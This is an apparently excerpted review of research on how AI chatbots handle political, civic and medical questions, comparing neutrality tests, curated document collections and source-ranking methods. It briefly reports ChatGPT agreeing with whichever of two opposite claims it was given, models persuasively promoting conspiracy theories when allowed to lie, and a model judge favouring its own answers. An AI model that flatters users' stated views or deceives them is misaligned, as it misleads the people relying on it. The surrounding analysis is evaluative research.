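Tests of political answers depend heavily on who decides what is balanced. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) chose 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, such as secularism in France, caste in India and the health service in Britain. Human experts on each topic wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference summary. A separate group then asked the free versions of eight chatbots short, neutral questions in English and local languages during 2025, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

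The answers sounded neutral more consistently than they covered the relevant sides. Average neutrality scores by country ranged from 3.75 in Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 in Britain. Scores for balance, which measured whether an answer included the relevant people and positions, ranged from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil. Balance was particularly weak in answers about historical violence and corruption.

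Chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" in West Papua, an Indonesian region with an independence movement, without conveying the extent of the allegations of abuse by security forces. They described French secularism as a principle and a subject of debate, but often left out the disputed laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021. Such vague wording doesn't openly favour either side, but readers can't tell from it who has accused whom of what, or on what evidence.

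The chatbots gave detailed accounts of the persecution of gay people in Egypt, which human-rights groups have documented for decades, and much vaguer accounts of West Papua. Dragomir and colleagues reasonably attribute this contrast to how much accessible documentation exists. Some omissions were unavoidable because the researchers asked for brief paragraphs, and differences between countries may partly reflect stricter or more lenient scorers, but neither point explains the contrast between Egypt and West Papua.

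Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, used automated judges in a much larger test. Its *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 questions about news and politics. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others from both main American parties helped define a good answer. According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the company interviewed its experts, turned their reasoning into criteria, had them apply the criteria to real answers, and then adjusted AI judges to match their assessments. The judges eventually agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

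The headline result was that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, neutrality or choice of sources. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed only because of a political lean or a poor source, such as a foreign state-controlled news outlet. Those are real faults, but a reader who hears "90% flawed" will probably assume that the share with factual errors is closer to 90%.

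Across all subjects, about 30% of answers had a factual error, and almost a quarter failed on neutrality. The error rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left far more often than right, while Grok leaned right far more often than left. Forum AI also gave the chatbots two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either.

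The neutrality figures are less certain than the error rates. Checkers can establish whether a date is wrong, but reasonable experts can disagree about whether an answer is partisan, as Forum AI acknowledges. If the judges disagree with the experts on 14% of verdicts and only about 25% of answers fail, the true failure rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A neutrality test may also penalise an answer for a conclusion that the evidence supports but one party dislikes. Evaluators can reduce that risk by deciding whether the question is about facts or values before they score an answer.

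In the two political tests, Grok had the highest average score of the eight chatbots in the 15-country study but the highest error rate of the four in Forum AI's. Dragomir and colleagues, who ran the 15-country study, asked for general descriptions of a country's institutions and disputes, while Forum AI often asked for current prices, dates and quotations. They also tested different versions of Grok. Neither result is a sound basis for calling Grok good or bad on politics in general.

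### What a fair answer contains

When the research is unsettled, a fair answer begins with that fact, then gives the main findings on each side, how strong they are, and what kind of study could decide between them. For example, one question Cattan and colleagues used is whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. Among the pages found, one reported weight loss and lower insulin needs in a few small human studies, one called fasting an effective treatment, and one advised people with diabetes against it. A helpful answer would explain that the evidence of benefit comes from small studies and that the warning is about safety, so fasting could both help and be risky. Summarising the pages as three opinions would be neutral but unhelpful. If nobody has studied the exact question, the answer should identify the closest study and explain how it differs.

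When the science is settled, the answer gives the conclusion first and then the evidence for it, without going on to list products and clinics. An answer about alternatives to chemotherapy could mention that some patients use acupuncture alongside their treatment to relieve symptoms, as long as it makes clear that acupuncture doesn't treat the cancer.

When the disagreement is about values, the answer should separate out the questions that research can help answer. For voter ID laws, those include how many eligible voters lack the documents, how often people impersonate other voters, and whether turnout falls after such a law. The chatbot can then set out how people weigh access to voting against security, in terms each side would accept as its own. It should name the actual laws and groups involved, because neutral answers in the 15-country study often lacked them.

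### Whether to state a verdict

A chatbot that never reached a conclusion would mislead people about settled science, because readers who see two positions described at equal length will assume that experts are divided. There is also a case for giving a verdict on unsettled questions, where "nobody has tested this yet" is a definite and useful conclusion. Zyskind's forced answers show that models can often reach that conclusion correctly.

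The main argument against verdicts is that people may believe them whether or not they are right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had leading models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory ended up trusting AI more than those who talked to one debunking it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This supports letting models give verdicts if they must base them on evidence, but the instruction can't help when a model misreads the evidence.

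The case against picking a winner is stronger on questions of values. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when people asked whom to vote for. A newspaper columnist may do the same, but readers know whose opinion it is and can buy another paper, whereas a chatbot passes the same bias on to millions of people who asked for information. Anthropic trains its models to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Critics can fairly reply that choosing which considerations to list is also a judgment, so a chatbot can't be completely neutral. That is a reason to show the considerations openly, but it doesn't require the chatbot to pick a winner.

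A sensible policy is therefore for a model to state a verdict on the evidence, even if the verdict is that the evidence is too thin, and to leave questions about contested values to the user. The drawback is that the model will also state its mistakes plainly. When Zyskind rebuilt the answers from the models' own judgments, using the same papers for all six models, 15% of Opus's answers and 18% of Fable's still failed to describe an open question as open, because the underlying judgments were wrong. A developer should measure how often a model's verdicts are right on the relevant kind of question before removing hedges from them.

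## Limiting a chatbot to a chosen collection of documents

A designer who doesn't trust a chatbot to judge web pages can limit its searches to a curated corpus, a collection of documents vetted in advance. If the vetting is sound, this keeps propaganda sites and planted pages out of the answers. The chatbot can still misread the documents, and it has nothing to cite when the collection doesn't cover the question.

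### Building the collection

Someone has to choose the documents. Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, uses about 670 articles that its contributors wrote and its editors approved. The choice can also depend on copyright. *OpenEvidence*, a review of an American AI tool for doctors, reports that, according to the tool's co-founder, the company trained it only on material it had the right to use. This material first came from US government agencies, and later also from journals that signed licensing deals, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

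OpenScholar, a system for reviewing scientific literature, has a much looser rule. The 45 million papers in its collection mainly had to be free for anyone to read (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). This rule keeps out blogs and sales pages, but not weak trials or papers with fabricated references. "Curated" can therefore mean that an editor approved every page, or only that every document is an academic paper.

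Somebody also has to keep the collection current. Evrópuvefurinn's articles date from 2011 to 2013, when Iceland last had an active bid to join the EU, and nobody has updated them since. OpenScholar's collection ends in October 2024, and the version that Asai and colleagues tested ended in January 2023, so the system also searches a live index of papers and a few academic sites for newer work. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a chatbot for long COVID that combines expert consensus documents with newer research. This suits a fast-moving subject, because a consensus statement can be out of date long before a committee revises it.

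The system then has to find the right passages. OpenScholar does this in five steps:

1. It cuts each paper into blocks of 250 words and adds the paper's title to each block, which produces 234 million passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. It converts the user's question in the same way and takes the 100 passages with the closest embeddings, plus whatever the live searches return.
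4. A second model reads the question alongside each passage and scores its relevance. The system adjusts the scores for how often other papers have cited the work, and keeps at most three passages per paper.
5. A language model writes an answer from the best passages, criticises its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks the citations.

Each step can introduce errors. A 250-word block may contain a striking result but not the paragraph that explains its limits. The adjustment for citations favours established work. This is usually reasonable, but it puts a new study that overturns an old one at a disadvantage.

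Finally, the designer has to decide what the chatbot does when nothing in the collection is relevant to the question, because a search for the closest passages will still return some. Evrópuvefurinn instructs its model to say when the articles don't contain enough information. OpenScholar searches outside its own collection. OpenEvidence declines questions that aren't medical, including a request for a poem about medicine.

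### Vetted articles and web search in Iceland

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of a curated corpus with the open web. The study tested both as sources of answers for Evrópuvefurinn before the service was relaunched. Evrópuvefurinn had been largely dormant for a decade when Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume accession talks.

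Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 287 questions based on parliamentary speeches, fact-checks and media reports about the EU debate. The service, which runs on Gemini models, then answered each question twice, once from the archive articles that most closely matched it and once from its own web searches. For the web answers, the prompt included a list of trusted sites and an instruction to prefer them to blogs and opinion columns, but a separate experiment showed that the list had little effect.

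Five reviewers scored the answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as factual accuracy and whether the answer addressed the question. They also flagged sources they considered unfit. They completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers, 262 from the archive and 187 from the web.

The reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the archive answers. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, so about 10% of their citations were flagged.

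Web search addressed far more of the questions than the archive did. Reviewers found that the answer addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations for web search and 48.5% for the archive. Among the 179 questions for which they reviewed both answers, web search alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8.

When the archive fell short, the model usually admitted it. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material was insufficient. Such a reply also tends to fail other criteria, because it contains little that a reviewer could call accurate or publishable. Einarsson and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the evaluations in which the reviewer found the question answered:

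| Criterion | Archive, all evaluations | Web, all evaluations | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Relevant sources | no clear difference | no clear difference | 78% | 65% |

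The archive is no longer at a disadvantage in the answered-only columns. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, and the archive is clearly ahead on the other three criteria.

Whether the archive or the web is the better choice depends on the service. In 100 evaluations at these rates, about 42 archive answers would both address the question and need only minor edits, compared with about 66 web answers. A service whose editors check each answer before publishing it would therefore get more usable drafts from the web. A service that answers the public live has more reason to prefer the archive, because no editor can catch a bad source before the public sees it.

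The answered-only columns also cover different sets of questions for each method. The archive covered only what its contributors had written about by 2013, and questions on those topics may have been easier. Comparing the methods only on questions that both answered would be fairer.

### Limits of the Icelandic study

Reviewers could flag an archive article only as outdated, and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the gap between 35% and 6% doesn't measure a difference in trustworthiness. They had no way to report that an archive article was biased. Einarsson and colleagues justify this on the grounds that editors had already vetted the archive, but in doing so they assumed the archive was trustworthy instead of testing it.

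The reviewers also knew which answers came from the web, because they had to look at the sources. Although the paper calls them experts, they were five social science students (three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate) chosen for their background in European affairs. They could probably recognise a partisan opinion column, but were less certain to notice a subtle mistake about fisheries law.

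Most answers had only one reviewer. Reviewers of the 82 answers that had more than one agreed 66% of the time about whether the answer addressed the question. The 43-point gap in coverage is too large for such disagreement to explain, but a second set of reviewers might not find the smaller differences in the table. Two reviewers each flagged a source in only six answers, which is too few to estimate how consistent the flags are.

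The reviewers left 77 comments on flagged web sources. They most often objected that the outlet was partisan (17 comments), the page was an opinion piece (16), or the answer should have cited the primary source instead of a report about it (15). Other comments were about broken links and paywalls. The 35% therefore includes some answers whose sources were merely second best.

A weak source was hard to detect from the text of the answer, so an editor who read only the text would probably miss many of the problems. Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to stay on topic and read well, and the small differences could be due to chance. Reviewers called fewer of them publishable (47%, against 81% of the others), but the reviewers had seen the sources.

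The archive's coverage is poor partly because of its age, since articles from 2013 can't describe a debate in 2026. But the archive also lacked an answer to the question in 55% of evaluations about historical context, where age should matter less. Updating the archive would help, but 670 articles may be too few for a subject as broad as the European Union.

### Fact-checking from a database of verdicts

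A curated corpus looks much more effective in a study of political fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could match the ratings that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The study used macro F1, which scores how accurately and completely a model identifies each of the six ratings, then averages the six scores. A perfect result is 1.

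Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup scored 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact articles, up from 0.27 without them. Across models, the summaries raised scores by an average of 233%. Without documents, models that reason step by step scored only 0.06 higher on average than ordinary ones.

The database made the task far easier than ordinary fact-checking, because it included PolitiFact's article on each claim being tested. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time. A model could usually succeed by copying the verdict, so it hardly needed to reason. The experiment therefore can't show, as DeVerna and colleagues conclude, that models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it.

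A better test would remove each claim's own fact-check and leave the related ones. In the similar test on medical questions described earlier, Gumus hid the relevant Cochrane reviews, and the models' scores fell sharply. A database of verdicts is still useful, because politicians and social media users repeat the same false claims for years. But it will help much less with a claim that nobody has checked yet.

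Web search also gave one model, GPT-4o, much of the same benefit, raising its score by 0.50. Adding the curated summaries raised it by another 0.16. The fact-checks were on the public web, and GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Google's Gemini models hardly ever cited a page and did worse with search. All these models are now old, and a current chatbot would probably find the published fact-checks more reliably.

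### OpenScholar in its own tests and in outside ones

Asai and colleagues, who developed OpenScholar, had 16 scientists compare its answers with 108 written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred the answers from OpenScholar's own small model 51% of the time, and those from a version running on GPT-4o 70% of the time. When *Nature* published the work in February 2026, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reported that OpenScholar cited sources about as accurately as human experts, while GPT-4o alone fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations.

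GPT-4o couldn't look anything up, so that comparison mainly shows the value of retrieval of any kind. The scientists may also have preferred OpenScholar's answers partly because they were longer. Its two versions wrote 706 and 1,447 words on average, compared with 424 for the human experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The developers attribute the preference mainly to the answers' greater breadth and depth. A longer review can be more useful, but a preference for it isn't evidence that it is more accurate.

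*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an outside evaluation, was less encouraging about these systems as a group. It tested 14 systems, including OpenScholar, by having them write the "related work" sections of 63 new computer science papers from the papers' abstracts. None scored above 31% overall. The overall score is a geometric mean of seven measures, so one very low result pulls it down, and a score of 31% doesn't mean that 69% of the writing was wrong. One of the seven measures compares how often other researchers have cited the system's chosen sources with how often they have cited the human author's. OpenAI's Deep Research, one of the better systems, scored only 12.4% on that measure.

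The result is also weak evidence about OpenScholar itself, because Patel and colleagues ran it with Meta's Llama 4 Scout instead of OpenScholar's own trained model. Systems that searched the open web didn't exceed 31% either. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar with the University of Washington. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a successor that searches more, gathering information in several rounds.

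### Specialist tools in medicine and law

The choice between a specialist tool and a general one matters more for doctors, and the evidence on it conflicts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American doctors to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 on the quality of its sources. None of the general models clearly won more often than it lost on accuracy.

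OpenEvidence had a large part in the study, although the researchers don't work for it. The company supplied the 620 questions, which its users had asked, and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. The 39-point lead on source quality comes from doctors who saw the answers without their citations, so they could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned. A smaller group who saw the citations gave similar results. OpenEvidence also won on questions from HealthBench, a public test that it didn't write, but its lead on accuracy there was only 14 points.

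A study published in June 2026 found the opposite. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenEvidence and another specialist tool, UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on two public tests and on 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve doctors judged the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them.

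OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It objected that the general models had probably seen the public tests during training. This is a serious problem for that part of the study but doesn't apply to the doctors' questions. The company also alleged a conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its system to build their own tool and it had refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

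The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the type of product that the questions came from did better. Doctors may use the two types for different things. Adam Rodman, a doctor who wasn't involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

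Smaller studies have also favoured general models. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, raters at several centres preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in the EU, without knowing which system had written each answer. An older comparison, *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, found ChatGPT-4o 2.5 times as likely to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for one heart valve. The confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 6.14, so the true advantage could have been tiny.

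GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the long COVID chatbot 4.31 out of 5 and OpenEvidence 4.27, a gap far too small to matter. Feng and colleagues' results also suggest caution about using a model as judge. When they had three models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models usually picked the same winner but often ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own answers.

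None of these studies can show what the choice of documents contributed, because the products also differ in their models, instructions and layout. Testing that would require giving one model the same questions with different documents, as Einarsson and colleagues did. The studies also don't measure whether patients did better.

Legal research tools can make errors even when they search a professional collection. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own libraries of cases and commentary. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support what they said, between 17% and 33% of the time. These figures are too old to apply to current products, but a model can still make such errors by misreading a real case in a good library, just as it can misread a web page.

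### The curator's views and omissions

The main objection to a curated corpus is that it imposes the curator's judgment on every user. A reader who sees an answer with sound references can't tell what the curator left out. The problem is worse when the curator is a public body. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, and that this conflicts with open access to information.

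A collection can leave out relevant sources unintentionally. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but results from the US searches agreed better with management guidelines. A collection built largely from American agencies and journals could have this effect. The study was small, and the clinicians who ran it also rated the results, so it only suggests a possible problem.

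Tests of curated systems can also hide the curator's mistakes. DeVerna and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched PolitiFact's verdict. If PolitiFact had misjudged a claim, they would have marked a model correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for getting the facts right.

Defenders of curation can reply that an open web search also leaves sources out. None of the 287 web answers in the Icelandic study cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The Icelandic news outlets that the answers did cite had audiences politically to the right of the general population, though that analysis covers only 153 references and describes the outlets' readers, not the articles. Still, nobody at the service had decided to leave out RÚV, and nobody could have explained its absence to a reader. The reply is a good argument against the idea that web search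 is neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular curator is fair.

A curator can better defend a collection by publishing the list of documents, the rule for choosing them and the date of the last update. Critics can then point to what is missing, which is much harder with search results that change from one day to the next. A service can also share control over its sources. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that independent experts could label how trustworthy sources are, or that users could choose which sites a search may draw on. They haven't tested either idea, and the second would let people exclude sources they expect to disagree with.

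Publishing the list doesn't guarantee balance, because each document can be sound while the collection covers only one side. Einarsson and colleagues propose that reviewers also rate the balance of each complete answer. A designer could look for gaps earlier by asking informed people on each side of a dispute which documents they would expect to find. On a settled scientific question, the designer should choose documents based on the evidence, or the collection will create false balance.

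The curator's omissions also matter less if the chatbot can look elsewhere. It could search the vetted documents first, turn to the web only when they fall short, and tell the reader which it used. At the rates in the Icelandic study, this would send about half the questions to the web. If 35% of those answers contained a source that a reviewer would flag, the share across all questions would be about 18%, roughly half the rate for web search alone. Most questions would still get an answer. The real figure could be higher than 18%, because the web may also have fewer good pages on questions that the archive doesn't cover.

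## Filtering and ranking sources

When a chatbot searches beyond a vetted collection, its designer can influence which pages it uses. The weakest method is to instruct the model to prefer certain sites. The designer can also have the search system rank reliable sources higher, have software remove every site that isn't approved, or have a second model check each page before the chatbot cites it. Stronger controls also allow the designer's misjudgments to do more harm.

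### Asking in the prompt

In April 2026, Einarsson and colleagues tested how much a list of trusted sites in the prompt changes what a chatbot cites. They used the web-search version of Evrópuvefurinn, the Icelandic service on EU affairs. The section of its prompt on choosing sources listed nearly 100 preferred sites, mostly those of EU bodies, governments, statistics offices and international organisations. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the service's 287 questions twice, once with this section and once without it, and got answers to 549 of the 574 requests.

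With the list, 21% of citations went to a listed site, compared with 12% without it. The average answer cited about 0.9 listed pages instead of 0.6. Removing the section that contained the list also removed the warnings about blogs and party websites, so the list alone may not explain this small gain.

The researchers counted citations but not search results, so their figures don't show whether Gemini received pages from listed sites but didn't cite them, or never received any. If the search engine rarely returned such pages, a more strongly worded prompt would hardly help.

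An unlisted site isn't necessarily unreliable. The list left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, which the Icelandic public rates as the country's most politically independent news outlet. Gemini cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it, and all 100 citations counted as unlisted.

Small technical differences seem to have affected the citations more than the list did. The service's own web answers never cited RÚV and relied heavily on Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster with a nationalist-leaning audience. In the experiment, the same model answered the same questions but cited Útvarp Saga only ten times in each half. The experiment ran a few days apart from the service's own answers, and the model had to return its citations in a fixed format instead of writing a reference list. Developers should therefore test the sources of the finished product, because the same model may cite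 quite different sources in another setup.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the service's own vetted articles, which they deliberately left off the list for the study. Their results are a reason to go further and give the model the relevant articles directly, since it may well ignore another source on the list.

### A reliability weight in the ranking

A search system usually ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that similarity by a weight for the type of source, which they call a reliability prior:

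score = similarity × weight

The system retrieves the 15 documents most similar to the question, scores them again, and gives the model the top five. It has to retrieve more than five because reordering only five wouldn't change which documents the model receives.

The researchers chose the weights by judgment. An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 to a question gets a score of 0.24. The last column of the table shows how similar to the question another document must be to get the same score.

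| Source type | Weight | Similarity needed to match the post |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | 0.80 |

When the weights differ this much, a barely relevant paper can outrank a post that directly answers the question. That may be acceptable for a question about drug interactions, but not for one about resetting a router.

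Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten medical questions on a collection of 120 documents. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading claims that the researchers wrote to resemble the questions. The weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The researchers defined relevance by topic, regardless of source, so the gain probably depends on which types of source happened to cover each topic in this small collection.

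The weights did much less to keep out the false documents, whose share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The results for every question still included at least one false document. This is a poor result for a test that favoured the method, since all ten false documents carried the low-weight labels "AI-generated" or "user-generated".

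The method assumes those labels are correct. On the open web, pages don't come with reliable labels, and someone who plants a false page can present it as a journal article. When the researchers gave false documents more respectable labels, the system was worse at keeping them out.

An optional step could also help a skilful forger. It finds the three documents most similar to a given document, multiplies each one's similarity by its weight, and adds a tenth of the total to the given document's weight. If an AI-generated page closely imitates three peer-reviewed papers, with a similarity of 0.80 to each, its weight rises from 0.30 to about 0.53. The papers can gain no more than 0.05, because the system caps weights at 1. In the test this step made little difference and, if anything, slightly helped to keep false documents out, but none of the forgeries was written to exploit it.

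### Weighting studies by their design

A system can apply the same idea to research papers, with weights for the type of study instead of the type of publisher. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, describe a program that searches PubMed and drafts recommendations for a clinical case. A language model reads each paper's abstract, extracts its claims, and gives each claim a score V from 0 to 1 for how sound the methods appear. The program then adjusts the score by a weight w for the study's design:

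V′ = min(V × w, 1)

The weights are 1.00 for a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies), 0.95 for a systematic review, 0.90 for a randomised trial, 0.70 for a cohort study, which follows a group of people over time, and 0.25 for expert opinion. Without them, a confident opinion piece could outscore a modestly written trial. These invented cases show where the weights help and where they mislead:

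| Source | V | w | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cohort study | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Confident expert opinion | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Poor trial with a well-written abstract | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Excellent cohort study | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Expert opinion the program can't classify | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The poor trial outranks the excellent cohort study. If a third of the trial's patients dropped out and the abstract doesn't mention it, the model has no way to lower V. The cohort study can't score above 0.70 however well its researchers ran it, even if the question is about a rare side effect that only a very large study could detect.

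The formula also can't raise a score, because none of the weights is above 1. The cap of 1 therefore has no effect. But under GRADE, reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence as well as lower it.

The last row of the table shows a flaw that a developer could easily fix. A study of unknown design gets a weight of 0.60, more than twice that of expert opinion, so an opinion piece gets a higher weight if the program fails to recognise it as one.

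The program labels whole recommendations even more crudely. It calls the evidence for a recommendation "Strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it. Two trials as small and badly run as the 40-person leg cramp trial described earlier would be enough, although reviewers using GRADE might rate such evidence very low.

Bâra and Oprea asked five psychologists to evaluate the program on up to 150 cases from a university counselling service. The psychologists rated its overall usefulness at 4.9 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for a basic version. The full program also filtered papers by relevance, removed duplicate claims, looked for contradictions and selected claims differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the weights. Testing the weights would require running the full program with every weight set to 1 and comparing the results of both versions against independent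 evidence grades.

A model can reasonably use design weights to decide which studies to read first, but they are too crude to decide what it should conclude, because a trial gets a weight of 0.90 however well or badly it was done.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A ranking weight only makes a bad source less likely to appear. An enforced allowlist keeps out every site that isn't on it, because software either limits the search to the listed sites or removes other results before they reach the model. A blocklist removes only the sites on it.

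By late 2025, developers could give Anthropic's web search tool a list of allowed or blocked sites, though not both in the same request, and could give OpenAI's a list of allowed sites. Ordinary users have fewer options. Einarsson and colleagues observe that few mainstream systems let people choose which sites the system may use to answer a question.

Enforcing a source list can leave very little to cite. If software had removed every citation to an unlisted site in the Icelandic experiment, nearly four fifths of all citations would have gone, including all those to RÚV, and many answers would have had no source left. Limiting the search to listed sites from the start would probably find more pages on those sites, but it wouldn't help where they have no relevant page.

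A blocklist reduces coverage less but works only against sites that someone has already identified. Material from a blocked propaganda outlet can still get through on a new domain, and a blocklist would not have blocked the planted pages in the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues until someone reported them.

Both kinds of list work poorly for sites that publish good and bad material. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, also has a section of opinion pieces by members of the public. In the main Icelandic study, every Vísir page that reviewers flagged as untrustworthy was one of these pieces. Filtering by domain either lets in the opinion pieces or shuts out the news reports. A designer can sometimes block one section by its web address, but this requires knowing how each site organises its pages.

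Whether to exclude a page can also depend on what the answer uses it for. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one openly anti-EU broadcaster. One reviewer flagged a source in an answer that used it for facts, but called the same source very appropriate in an answer about public debate on a disputed claim. A blocklist would have removed the source from both answers.

### A check before the source is cited

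A check of this kind can take the claim into account. Einarsson and colleagues propose having a second language model judge each cited page against explicit criteria before the reader sees the answer. They haven't built this checker, but the likely steps are clear:

1. The chatbot drafts an answer and links each claim to a page.
2. The checker receives the claim, the page and the criteria, for example that an opinion piece can support a statement about its author's views but not a statistic.
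3. It approves the page, asks for a better one or rejects it.
4. If it rejects the page and the chatbot finds no replacement, the chatbot removes or rewrites the claim as well as the link.

The last step matters because chatbots often use pages without citing them, as Amani and colleagues found. A checker that deleted only the link would leave the bad source's claim in the answer and make it harder to trace.

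The researchers suggest using the 128 flags their reviewers put on sources to write the criteria and test the checker. The flags are a useful start, but some of the reasoning behind them is doubtful. One reviewer called odd formatting "always a sign of unreliability", which would count against many small organisations with old websites. Another was unsure about a blog that gave no references but was written by an experienced specialist. A checker that matched the flags perfectly would repeat such judgments.

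Checking every page also adds cost and delay. A service could reduce both by checking only pages from sites that aren't on a trusted list, though a trusted site can still publish an opinion piece or a mistake.

### Who decides which sources count

All four methods depend on somebody's judgment of sources. The Icelandic list came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project. Only two of the 11 sites under "reputable news outlets" were from Icelandic newsrooms, the *Reykjavík Grapevine* and *Iceland Monitor*, and both publish in English. The service answers questions in Icelandic, so its prompt steered it away from almost all the news coverage its readers would recognise.

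The same heading included European Movement Ireland, a group that promotes Ireland's ties with the EU, although the prompt elsewhere warned against using advocacy groups as evidence. In the main study, one reviewer objected that an article was not neutral because the European Movement had published it. An opponent of EU membership could fairly cite the inclusion of European Movement Ireland as a sign of bias.

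Commercial and volunteer ratings cover more sites but also have gaps. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used Media Bias/Fact Check to rate the sources that three chatbots found for English questions. They warn that its ratings cover only Western sources and shouldn't be used to evaluate answers in other languages. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give an "unknown" source a weight of 0.35 and a blog 0.50. If a developer using these weights treated every unrated site as unknown, an unrated public broadcaster from a small country could rank below a blog.

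A model that finds mostly credible sources can also draw them from a narrow range of sites. On factual questions, 77% of the rated sources that GPT-5.4 found had high credibility, the highest share among the three models in the study by Ceron and colleagues. But they came from only 802 different sites, compared with 4,950 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 5,844 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A designer who measures only credibility wouldn't notice this difference in the number of sites.

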